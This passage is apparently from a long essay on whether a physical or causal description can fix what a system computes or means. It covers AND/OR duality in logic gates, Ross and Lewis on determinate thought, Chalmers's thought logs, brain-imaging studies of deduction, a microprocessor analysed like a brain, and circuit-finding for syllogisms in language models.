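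Their example of a re-coding that fails has two variables, like the lamp box. Let Y2 equal X2, and let Y1 be 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1. Setting X1 to 0 then means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1. This is a different kind of operation, because the value the researcher puts into Y1 depends on the state of the rest of the system.

This gives a precise reason to object to some maps, but it doesn't determine which blocks a researcher should start with. Treating each unit of the rebuilt lamp box as its own block rules out even the 45-degree rotation, while treating a whole layer as one block permits any scrambling of that layer.

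*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that an algorithm should be a much more compact description than the program that implements it. This requirement would stop someone from calling a complete list of a network's weights its algorithm. It wouldn't exclude the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues use, which are only a few lines long, because all the complexity is in the maps between the algorithms and the networks. A researcher would also have to count the size of the map and decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to make that trade. They note that researchers never resolved the same difficulty with probes, which are small networks trained to read information out of larger ones.

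Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. If an algorithm describes how a system works, it should help predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child does the task with shapes and faces, and a psychologist thinks she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she fails when arrows replace the faces, the psychologist was wrong about what she had learned. The experiment with new names is the best evidence for this approach because it distinguished a trained model from a random one when the usual score could not. However, it involved only one algorithm and one size of model.

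Geiger and colleagues also cite that paper to support the stronger claim that the contorted maps are very hard to learn even with flexible networks. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but it doesn't fit the results for Pythia, where flexible maps usually reached perfect scores.

How well a map generalises is a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in explanations. But a finite test can't rule out every rival. A map that works for all premises of up to 4,000 letters might fail for longer ones, just as a reasoner might follow bent Barbara. The researcher also has to choose the new inputs. For Barbara, she can choose them by shape, putting unfamiliar words in the same positions. In another case that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers asked a language model whether a price lay between two numbers, then changed the currency from dollars to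 lira. They knew the change didn't affect the comparison because they understood the question.

Errors raise a related difficulty. Suppose a network fits the algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A longer algorithm with an exception for that input fits the network perfectly. Anyone who says that the network *misrepresented* the objects has to prefer the simpler algorithm, although it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference could be justified if the simpler algorithm predicts more, or if a larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and corrects it. The second justification is close to what Sellars would have said, and both resemble the replies to Kripke about the boy who forgets to carry.

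Their account can also assign contents to the variables inside a system, but only if the inputs and outputs already have contents. The X1 direction in the rebuilt lamp box stands for "all S are M" because the owners use the first input for that premise. An investigator who has only the physical description doesn't have those contents to start from. She can find the direction, swap it and predict the lamp's response. But even the name "AND gate" may be open to dispute, since *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a device that counts as AND or OR depending on what uses its output.

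## One device with several logical readings, and what could decide between them

The name "AND gate" depends on which voltage counts as true. The lamp box's owners count 5 volts as true, but someone else could count it as false. The table lists the voltage at the lamp for each setting of the wires and shows the truth values for each row under both readings.

| Wire A | Wire B | Lamp | If high is true | If high is false |
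|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high is true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the box computes AND. If high is false, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the box computes OR. An engineer who knows how every part works and what the box would do at any setting still has only the first three columns. Interventions don't distinguish AND from OR here, because both algorithms predict the right voltage after every one.

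Whether the box's behavior matches a valid inference depends on whether high means true or false. When both wires are high, the box goes from two true premises to a true conclusion if high means true, but from two false premises to a false conclusion if high means false. The second step is a fallacy in a syllogism, because false premises can lead to a true conclusion. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish are mammals" are both false, but "all whales are mammals" is true. The OR reading is correct if the lamp stands for "at least one of the premises is true", but then the box isn't drawing the syllogism's conclusion.

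Logicians call AND and OR duals, because exchanging true and false throughout turns each into the other. Some functions are their own duals, such as negation and the majority vote of three inputs. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, only four are their own duals, and each of those ignores one input. So every gate that uses both inputs can be read as two different functions, depending on which physical state counts as true. Larger circuits usually have the same ambiguity. A formula in *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) implies that only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs is its own dual. That figure counts all functions equally, though, so it may not hold for the circuits that engineers build or that evolve.

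There are still more readings if each wire can have its own code. If high means true on wire A but false on wire B and at the lamp, the output is false only when A is true and B is false, so the box computes "if A, then B".

### The same form with a different subject

Someone can also keep reading high as true but change what the sentences are about. Wire A could stand for "S is shorter than M", wire B for "M is shorter than P" and the lamp for "S is shorter than P". The box works equally well for heights and classes. The box that draws its conclusions by copying terms has the same ambiguity, because copying works for both subjects.

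Each extra rule a system follows rules out some readings and leaves others. A system that accepts "all whales are whales" isn't using "shorter than", because nobody is shorter than himself. It might be using "at most as tall as". But of any two people, one is at most as tall as the other, so a system that accepts neither "all cats are dogs" nor "all dogs are cats" isn't ranking heights. It could still be about which whole numbers divide which: 2 divides 6 and 6 divides 12, so 2 divides 12, but neither 4 nor 6 divides the other.

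Another reading keeps the same subject matter but replaces every class with its complement, everything outside the class. "All S are M" becomes "all non-S are non-M", which is equivalent to "all M are S", because an M outside S would have to be a non-M. In the same way, "all M are P" becomes "all P are M", and the conclusion "all S are P" becomes "all P are S". The result is Barbara again, with S and P swapped. Unlike the OR reading of the syllogism, this reading never turns a valid step into a fallacy.

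The complement reading turns "all whales are mammals" into "all mammals are whales", which is false, so facts about whales count against it. But suppose an interpreter also reverses the word order, so that "all X are Y" says that all Y are X. "All whales are mammals" then means that all non-mammals are non-whales, which is true in exactly the same circumstances as the ordinary reading. Nobody could rule out this revised reading by checking which complete sentences are true.

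### Whether the gate has one computational identity

Philosophers disagree about what these examples show. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) sets out two arguments that computation requires representation. In one, Mark Sprevak argues from the swap between AND and OR that a gate performs a definite logical operation only if its voltages represent something, even just 0 and 1. He wanted a thin notion of representation, which, as Dewhurst explains elsewhere, need not involve anything with a mind.

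Oron Shagrir's example produces two readings without swapping true and false. The inputs and output of a lamp box can each be low, middle or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we group middle with low and call only high true, the box computes AND. If we group middle with high and call both true, it computes OR. Shagrir argued that the task a system performs gives its states content, and that this content settles which grouping is right. On this view, we can't first establish what a system computes and then use that to explain what its states mean.

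*Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* accepts that facts outside such a device can make a difference to which logical reading applies, but denies that these facts are semantic. It holds that they are facts about how voltages affect what the device does, and that talk of representation is an interpretation added to them.

Dewhurst thinks the voltages alone fix the computation. An engineer can distinguish the lamp box from its mirror image, a gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low, without deciding which voltage is true. This avoids semantic terms, but it also means that an AND gate that runs on water pressure doesn't compute the same thing as an electrical one. Dewhurst admits that, taken to the extreme, his view implies that no two physical devices compute the same thing, and he isn't sure how best to respond. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*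 (2019) argues that he gives up too quickly on the idea that different devices can compute the same thing. Either way, we can use his proposal to tell which gate is in the box, but not whether the gate combines premises with AND.

Gualtiero Piccinini also rejects semantic tests. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he identifies computational states by their functions within a mechanism. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's device performs several computations at once, and thinks the context determines which of them explains what the device does.

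Fresco and colleagues go further in accepting the ambiguity. They think there is often no fact about which function a part computes, and that a brain might benefit from this by using one part for several jobs. Their main example is a neuron that helps a locust escape from approaching objects. One region of the cell combines a signal about the object's size with one about its speed. The region can be said to add, but also to multiply, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. For example, the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is the logarithm of 100,000. Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found that earlier parts of the neuron compress signals roughly as logarithms do and that a later part approximately reverses the compression. The neuron as a whole therefore multiplies, although its middle region, considered alone, still does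 both.

The neighbours of an ambiguous part can favour one description of it, but they may be ambiguous too. Fresco and colleagues accept that the result may then be only relative, meaning that if the surrounding parts compute one function, the middle part computes another. The chain of parts can end in something that isn't a computation, such as an animal's jump, but that doesn't always settle which description is right. The same behaviour can be described as jumping when two signals are both high or as staying put when at least one is low.

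### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

James Ross drew a much stronger conclusion from similar examples. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that some thinking can't be wholly physical. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, reduces the argument to a syllogism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a syllogism, is always determinate.
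2. Physical processes never are.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

A process is determinate in this sense if it has one form and excludes every incompatible form. The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise.

Ross supported the premise about thinking with an example of valid reasoning. Someone who reasons "if p then q; p; so q" uses a form that never leads from truth to falsehood, even in cases too long for her to say aloud. Ross held that if her thinking had this form no more than it had some invalid one, it wouldn't be valid reasoning. He also thought denying the premise was self-defeating, because a person who says she only simulates addition must have in mind a definite function that she falls short of, and thinking of a definite function is already formal thinking.

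Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, replies that Ross hardly explains his "pure forms" and gives no good reason to think that logical thinking needs them. The reply has some force. When a student infers a conclusion from two premises about whales, her argument is valid because of the form of its sentences. It doesn't obviously follow that an event in her must also contain that form, with every possible case settled in advance. And even if Ross is right that she can think of addition and nothing else, he still needs the premise about physical processes to show that her ability has a non-physical source.

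Ross supported that premise with a version of Kripke's "quus" in which the odd results come too late for anyone to observe. Any machine that has added correctly so far also fits a function that gives x + y for the first 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 afterwards. Kripke's sceptic concluded that there is no fact about which function is in use, whereas Ross concluded that the machine doesn't add at all and only "adds the way puppets walk". He wrote that people do add, so they are not merely physical.

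The physicist Robert Oerter objected that this is inconsistent. According to *Can machines beg the question* (Feser 2013), Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add, and claimed that Ross's argument applies to her as much as to a machine. Ross could answer that we already know that people add but don't know that machines do. That answer depends heavily on how Hilda knows that she is adding and not doing something that differs from addition only in cases she will never reach.

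Moving the odd results out of reach also has a problem. Ross is right that a machine can't do both everything it does and everything it might have done, but the laws in a complete physical description also cover what it might have done. Like a follower of bent Barbara, a machine that started adding 1 after 10⁴⁰ years would need an extra part, in this case a clock, unless the laws themselves changed. The swap between AND and OR needs no extra part, so it supports Ross's premise better than his own example does.

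But that swap concerns a gate considered by itself. Ross claimed that even the whole cosmos is indeterminate, so he would have to show that the gate's users, causes and history don't determine which logical reading is correct. He would also have to explain how being immaterial gives a thought one definite form, since Kripke's argument, if it works, counts against dualists too.

### Use, causes and history

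In one family of theories, a state gets its meaning from how the system uses it. Sellars explained an expression's meaning by the rule-governed moves it takes part in, although Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, complains that Sellars never made clear what these moves are. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defends a related view, conceptual role semantics, which he describes as a form of functionalism.

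The lamp box is too simple for the roles of wires A and B to show which one stands for "all S are M" and which for "all M are P". The two wires have the same role, since each helps to light the lamp only when the other is high. A larger network could give them different roles, but size alone doesn't remove the ambiguity between AND and OR. If an interpreter exchanges true and false throughout a network, every AND gate becomes an OR gate, every OR gate becomes an AND gate, and every NOT gate remains a NOT gate. The new reading fits the whole network as well as the old one did.

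We can decide between the readings only if accepting a sentence differs from rejecting it somewhere outside the network. Sellars's account includes the steps from seeing something to speaking and from speaking to acting. The box's owners supply such a step when they write down "all S are P" after the lamp lights, and they may then rely on that sentence.

Block distinguishes narrow meaning, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, from wide meaning, which includes whom the thought is about. Suppose a teenager has an exact duplicate on a distant planet, and both think "Michael Jackson struts". The duplicate's idol is a different man, who can't strut and uses a stuntman, so her thought is false while the first girl's is true. The thoughts have the same narrow meaning because they play the same role in each girl's head, but their wide meanings differ. Similarly, two identical lamp boxes,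 one used for whales and the other for heights, have the same internal role but different subjects.

Narrow meaning requires only a physical description of the system itself, while wide meaning requires one that also covers its surroundings. If the relevant moves in Sellars's theory are the ones that speakers *ought* to make, the theory also needs the word "ought", though it doesn't need anything more to exist in the world.

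On causal theories, what a state means depends on what normally causes it. Suppose the box is connected to two doors, so that a wire is high (5 volts) when its door is shut and low when its door is open. On the AND reading, the wires stand for "door A is shut" and "door B is shut", and both sentences are true when the lamp is lit. On the OR reading, they stand for "door A is open" and "door B is open", and both are false when the lamp is lit. The two readings always agree about the doors, so the choice between them is harmless. They would conflict only if both used the same sentences. If both used "door A is open", for example, the causes would favour the OR reading, because shutting the door makes the wire high and only the OR reading treats high as false.

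Causes also count against the complement reading, since whales prompt people to say "whale" much more reliably than other things do. They help less with "all", which doesn't name anything that could trigger a detector. A causal theory also has to explain why a wire indicates the door and not the magnet in its sensor, which is Popper's problem about the cat again. If the theory can explain this, it only extends the physical description to include the surroundings, without adding anything non-physical.

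A mechanism's history might explain mistakes better. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* uses the purpose a mechanism serves to decide what it computes. On such a view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake because its ancestors survived by eating flies. Natural selection is a physical process, so this theory only extends the physical description into the past. But the frog's ancestors also survived by snapping at small dark moving things, so a defender has to explain why the history supports the reading "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing".

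The lamp box has a different kind of history. It is a device for syllogisms because its makers intended it to be one, but intentions already have meaning. Until someone explains those intentions in physical terms, appealing to the box's purpose only moves the question from the box to its makers. Block would say that the box inherits its meaning, as words on a page do.

### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

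Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, particles and past, and the causal laws that apply to him. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could carry out such an investigation.

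Lewis presupposed that the physical facts determine what Karl believes and means, at least as far as anything does. Two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs or meanings. This contradicts the determination claim, but Lewis didn't try to prove it. He also noted that it doesn't imply that facts about belief can be stated in the language of physics, although he thought they could be if we understand that language broadly.

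Six principles connect the physical facts to the rest:

- *Charity*: Karl mostly believes and wants what he ought to, by our standards, given his life and evidence.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other.
- *Generativity*: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
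- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- *The triangle*: his beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behaviour and evidence, and then find meanings for his sentences that fit them.

Suppose Karl uses a lamp box when he picks mushrooms. He sets wire A high for "all the mushrooms in this basket are chanterelles" and wire B high for "all chanterelles are edible". He eats the mushrooms if the lamp lights and throws them away if it stays dark. On the AND reading, he eats them because he has concluded that they are edible. On the OR reading, he eats them exactly when he rejects that conclusion. On the heights reading, the lamp gives him no reason to eat anything. An interpreter could save the OR reading by supposing that Karl wants to be poisoned, but Charity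 counts against that.

The complement reading with the reversed word order remains possible because it gives each of Karl's sentences the same truth conditions as the ordinary reading. Lewis accepted this kind of ambiguity, agreeing that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts mean. He also accepted that several interpretations might fit someone with confused desires equally badly. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could differ about beliefs, desires or truth conditions and both fit perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved that his principles allowed this, it would show only that some principles were still missing, so no example could refute his view, which he fairly called a credo.

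Lewis's method widens the physical description to include every physical fact about Karl. Lewis thought its principles spelled out what we mean by words such as "belief", so they don't add non-physical facts about Karl. But the principles use the words "believe" and "ought", so the method can't help someone who lacks those concepts, such as the observer from Saturn.

*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) corrects the earlier paper's focus on one person, Karl. A faulty pocket calculator can be in the state that stores a certain number, even if the fault stops that state from having its usual effects, because the state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Likewise, an interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's kind. This explains how a lamp box with a cracked joint can still hold a premise. It also raises the question of which kind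 matters, since most gates with the same wiring have nothing to do with syllogisms. Lewis accepted that meaning is indeterminate to the extent that different choices of kind favour different interpretations.

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson criticise the step from behaviour to beliefs. Lewis relied on decision theory, where a theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can calculate degrees of belief and desire that represent them. But a preference for tea over coffee already has content, and a physical description gives only the movement of a hand towards a cup. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any interpreter who relies on existing decision theories will face one of three problems: the facts fit several interpretations, the theory doesn't apply to ordinary people, or the interpreter needs information she can't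 have.

If they are right, a major argument against the determination claim fails. They haven't shown that the claim is true, since the physical facts might settle what someone believes even if no interpreter could deduce it.

### Chalmers's thought log

Lewis admitted that nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers come much closer to having them for an artificial neural network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a version of Lewis's project for such systems. It starts from a network's structure, weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment, and aims to find the network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot.

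Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system doesn't tell us which proposition it represents. If *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system can treat the same proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Likewise, in a syllogism, a system that represents "all whales are animals" may be concluding it, wondering about it or supposing it.

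His central challenge is to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also record reasons by linking each attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. For the syllogism Barbara, it would record the judgements that all whales are mammals and that all mammals are animals, with links from both to the judgement that all whales are animals. Such a log would be close to a direct answer to whether the system made the inference.

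Producing such a log requires a theory of what gives states their content. Chalmers divides the main ideas into those about information, or what a state responds to, and those about use, or what it brings about. He thinks a theory probably needs both, and says that nobody has a complete one. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat can have. This makes the log easier to start, but an entry would then not show that a system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

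The starting point also depends on interpretation, since activations are voltages already read as numbers. Engineers know how to read them because they designed the encoding, an advantage nobody has with a brain.

Existing methods supply parts of a log. Kevin Meng and colleagues located activity in a language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the model so that it answered "Rome" and gave travel advice to match. This is evidence from use. But the change was fragile. When later researchers asked the edited model to complete "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

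Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and tested both whether its activity carried information about the board and whether the network used that information. They trained probes to read from the activity which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activity so that the probes read a white tile instead of a black one, the network's moves fit the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence that the network represents the board than a probe alone could provide. However, the researchers needed to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and that kind of information is much harder to get outside games and other small artificial worlds.

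Even the Othello network has an ambiguity like the one in the lamp box. It learned from lists of moves, each of which names only a square. The rules treat the two colours alike, except that Black moves first. Swapping black and white throughout would give a game in which White moves first, but the lists of legal moves would be the same. A log entry such as "there is a black tile on e4" would therefore have to depend on facts outside the network, such as the rule book's convention that Black starts.

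## Deduction in brain scans and in a fully mapped microprocessor

Neuroscientists who look for deduction in the brain choose the arguments their volunteers read and know which ones are valid, just as the researchers who studied the Othello network knew which tiles were on the board. Their usual tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a sign of nearby neural activity. Each measurement covers a small cube of tissue that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Since a brain does many things at once, researchers average the signal over one kind of trial, subtract the average for another kind, and see where a reliable difference remains. They call this subtraction a contrast.

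### Barbara in the scanner

In *Dissociation of Mechanisms Underlying Syllogistic Reasoning*, Goel, Buchel and colleagues (2000) scanned 11 people as they judged 60 syllogisms, half of them valid. Thirty were about familiar things, such as "all dogs are pets, all pets are furry, so all dogs are furry". The other 30 used letters, as in "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Both examples have the logical form known as Barbara. The three sentences of each syllogism appeared three seconds apart. On control trials, the third sentence had nothing to do with the first two, so volunteers could stop reasoning and answer no. The researchers subtracted the brain activity on these trials, hoping to isolate the activity involved in finishing an argument.

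Familiar content activated a left temporal region that helps process the meaning of language, while letters activated a parietal region that helps with spatial tasks. Several areas responded to both, including part of the left prefrontal cortex. Volunteers did about equally well on the two sets, with 79 and 77 per cent correct. Some psychologists think people deduce by applying rules to sentence-like representations, and others think they build something like a spatial model. Goel and colleagues concluded that people have both systems and that the content of an argument largely determines which one they use. The same syllogism activated different regions depending on whether it was about dogs or letters, which makes it harder for an observer to recognise Barbara by its physical signature.

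Monti, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, criticised the control trials. Volunteers could reject an unrelated conclusion just by noticing a new noun. They could also work out what followed from the premises before the third sentence showed them which kind of trial they were on. Subtracting the control trials might then remove brain activity due to reasoning along with the unrelated activity.

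They also cited evidence that time pressure may have led Goel's volunteers to go by the "atmosphere" of the premises, accepting an "all" conclusion because both premises say "all". That shortcut gives the right answer for Barbara, but it would also lead someone to conclude that all cats are dogs because all cats and all dogs are animals. So a volunteer could answer correctly in the scanner without deducing the answer.

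### Hard and easy deductions

To avoid a separate control task, Monti and colleagues compared hard deductions with easy ones that used nearly the same words. Given "if the block is round, it isn't red" and "the block is round", people easily conclude that the block isn't red. Given the same conditional and "the block is red", they take longer to conclude that it isn't round. In a test outside the scanner, the easy form took 6.8 seconds on average and the hard form took 14.5.

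Ten students in the scanner then judged arguments about blocks and made-up words, and another twelve judged arguments about faces and houses. In both groups, the hard deductions produced more activity in mostly left-sided frontal and parietal areas. These areas barely overlapped with those active while the students read the first premise. Monti and colleagues suggested that two frontal regions carry out the deduction and that the others keep track of the argument's structure. But one of the two also tends to respond to tasks that simply take longer, so activity there is weak evidence that someone is deducing.

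Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, gave 15 students the same sentences twice, once to judge whether the conclusion followed and once to check the grammar. Half of the arguments depended on words such as "if" and "or", and the rest on who did what to whom, as in the step from "it was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y taking X". After the researchers subtracted the activity measured in the grammar trials, only the "if" and "or" arguments had produced extra activity in the two frontal regions. The arguments about who did what activated language areas instead.

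Experiments this small can easily mislead, so other researchers have pooled them. Prado, Chadha and Booth (2011), in *The brain network for deductive reasoning*, combined 28 imaging studies and found a core system, mainly on the left side of the brain, with subsystems for different types of argument. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, used 38 articles and also found regions on the left, most of them frontal. But *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* argues that the core system Prado's team found handles reasoning that new information can overturn, which is not strictly deduction.

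In the newest study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) first located each volunteer's language network by comparing responses to sentences and lists of nonsense words. Sentences raised the signal there by about 1.55 percentage points more than nonsense did. When 23 volunteers judged easy and hard deductions like those about the block, the network responded strongly to both, as expected when people read sentences. But the difference in response, hard minus easy, was −0.04 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

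The hard deductions also produced no extra activity in the multiple-demand network, a group of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. They did produce extra activity in other frontal and parietal areas, and *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a 2025 preprint, describes a frontal network for such reasoning. These findings conflict with *A Cortical Surface-Based Meta-Analysis of Human Reasoning*, which places the activity common to deduction and induction in the multiple-demand network.

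Kean and colleagues also tested two men with extensive damage to their language areas. Both scored at or near chance on grammar tests. Yet one worked out 19 of 25 hidden rules for transforming lists of numbers, the other worked out 39 of 40, and both did much better than average for their age on visual puzzles. This is good evidence that people can reason without much grammar. It is weaker evidence about deduction, because the list task tests induction, the puzzles mix induction and deduction, and neither man could attempt a verbal syllogism. Another study of brain damage, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), links reasoning to the right side of the brain, whereas the scans mostly link it to the left.

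### The answer key

None of the main contrasts in these experiments compares valid arguments with invalid ones. When Monti and colleagues tried that comparison in their first group, no region was more active for valid arguments, though a right frontal area was more active for invalid ones about blocks. *Paradoxical Reasoning* likewise reports a single network for valid and invalid deductions. This makes sense, since a person has to check an argument before she knows whether it is valid. Her brain states must still differ somewhere, because she presumably presses different keys for "valid" and "invalid". But that difference would only show an observer her answer, which could be wrong.

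Validity matters earlier, when researchers decide which data to use. Students could take part in the 2007 experiments only if they had judged at least 28 of 32 practice arguments correctly. The researchers then discarded every trial with a wrong answer, along with its matched trial. Someone who didn't know the right answers could not have selected the same scans. According to *Seeing inferences*, activity in one left frontal area predicts when people reason correctly, but researchers could find this pattern only after someone had marked the answers.

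One of Goel's contrasts also required knowing which statements were true. It compared arguments in which logic and belief agreed with arguments in which they clashed, such as a valid argument with a false conclusion. Accuracy was 84 per cent when they agreed and 74 per cent when they clashed, and two right prefrontal areas were more active when they clashed. A program could sort valid syllogisms from invalid ones by the form of the sentences, but it could not tell from the form whether a statement such as "all swans are black" is true.

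Once someone has sorted the trials, the subtraction works just as well if the labels are 0 and 1. An analyst who didn't know that 1 marked the trials on which logic and belief conflicted would still find that two right prefrontal areas respond more on those trials.

### A chip running Donkey Kong

Brain scans are far from a complete physical description. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system for which they had one, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they had come from a brain.

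They began by damaging the chip, forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, a little under half of all the transistors, seemed to make no difference.

Jonas and Kording point out that those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only game that, before its first picture, does an addition with a carry into the last column. A faulty transistor in that column would then stop only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had included a fourth game that needed the same carry, the fault would have stopped two games, although nothing about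 the transistor had changed. The test can also miss an essential transistor if it has to be on the whole time, because being stuck on does it no harm.

Neuroscientists often look for tuning by plotting how fast a neuron fires against some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording next did the same with transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotting the rate against the brightness of the pixel that the console had just displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They showed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. Their explanation is that both the picture and the transistors' activity probably changed from one stage of the game to the next.

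They measured correlations among 64 transistors and found that most pairs were weakly correlated or uncorrelated. Yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Logic gates can easily produce this combination. If two wires go high and low independently at random, and a third is high when exactly one of them is high, then any two of the three wires are uncorrelated. But all three are never high at once, which would happen an eighth of the time if they were independent. Someone who looked only at correlations between pairs would not detect the gate.

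They also averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, much as fMRI does with brain tissue, and found rhythms that resembled those of real brains but were by-products of the computation. They tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's. The test detected some real connections, such as the influence of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it indicated a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

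Jonas and Kording came closer with one method, which reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could identify the matches only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

None of this revealed how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers in its arithmetic unit. The adder is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Many electrical engineering students can explain this. The simulator could already predict every voltage without anyone having to explain how the chip works.

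### Looking for an adder

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to do better on a brain. The chip was the easier case in most respects, since it has only one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. They accept that one should be careful about generalising from a processor to a brain, where the methods might still work. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors do, and brain areas may be more specialised, which would make tuning more informative.

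They themselves are more hopeful, and argue that better experiments and hypotheses would have recovered much of the chip's logic. Damaging a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic instead of running games, which use many operations at once. They also suggest methods that explicitly look for hierarchies or compare several processors. Above all, they could have looked for adders if they had started from the idea that the chip contains them.

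Such a search can be quick. Suppose an engineer suspects that an adder for two binary digits and a carry lies somewhere among 20 wires. She picks three wires as inputs, tries all eight settings, and looks for two other wires, one that is high when an odd number of inputs are high and one that is high when at least two are. There are 1,140 ways to pick the three inputs, so she needs 9,120 runs. The simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second, so at one cycle per run she would finish in about nine seconds. She doesn't have to decide which voltage counts as 1, because exchanging high and low turns AND into OR but leaves this pattern unchanged.

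The search uses no semantic words, but someone with no concept of addition would have no reason to look for this pattern rather than any of countless others. The chip therefore provides only limited evidence about the recognition claim. Standard methods did not reveal the logic even with complete data, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. But the researchers applied those methods without using what they knew about processors, so the failure doesn't show that a reader with the right concepts would fail too. She could probably find the adder. The brain scans can't settle whether she could also find an inference, because the experimenters knew which tasks involved inference before they scanned anyone.

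## Circuits in language models identified with logical inference

Several groups have looked for logical inference in language models by altering the outputs of attention heads and observing the effects, much as an engineer looking for an adder in a chip can set any wire high or low and see what follows. They report finding circuits, each a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers usually name a circuit after its task, so one that completes syllogisms is called a circuit for syllogistic reasoning. These names aren't always supported by the measurements, even though the measurements can be repeated.

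### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with a prompt such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. The researcher marks C as the right continuation, picks B as a wrong one to compare it with, and calculates

δ = score of C − score of B

The ratio of the two probabilities is e to the power δ, so if δ is 2, C is about 7.4 times as likely as B. She has already supplied some labels. She chose the text because she recognised it as Barbara, and she knows which letter completes the conclusion.

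Next she writes a second, nearly identical prompt with a different correct answer. In "All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are", the premises no longer share a term, so C doesn't follow. She uses her own judgement to decide which change breaks the inference.

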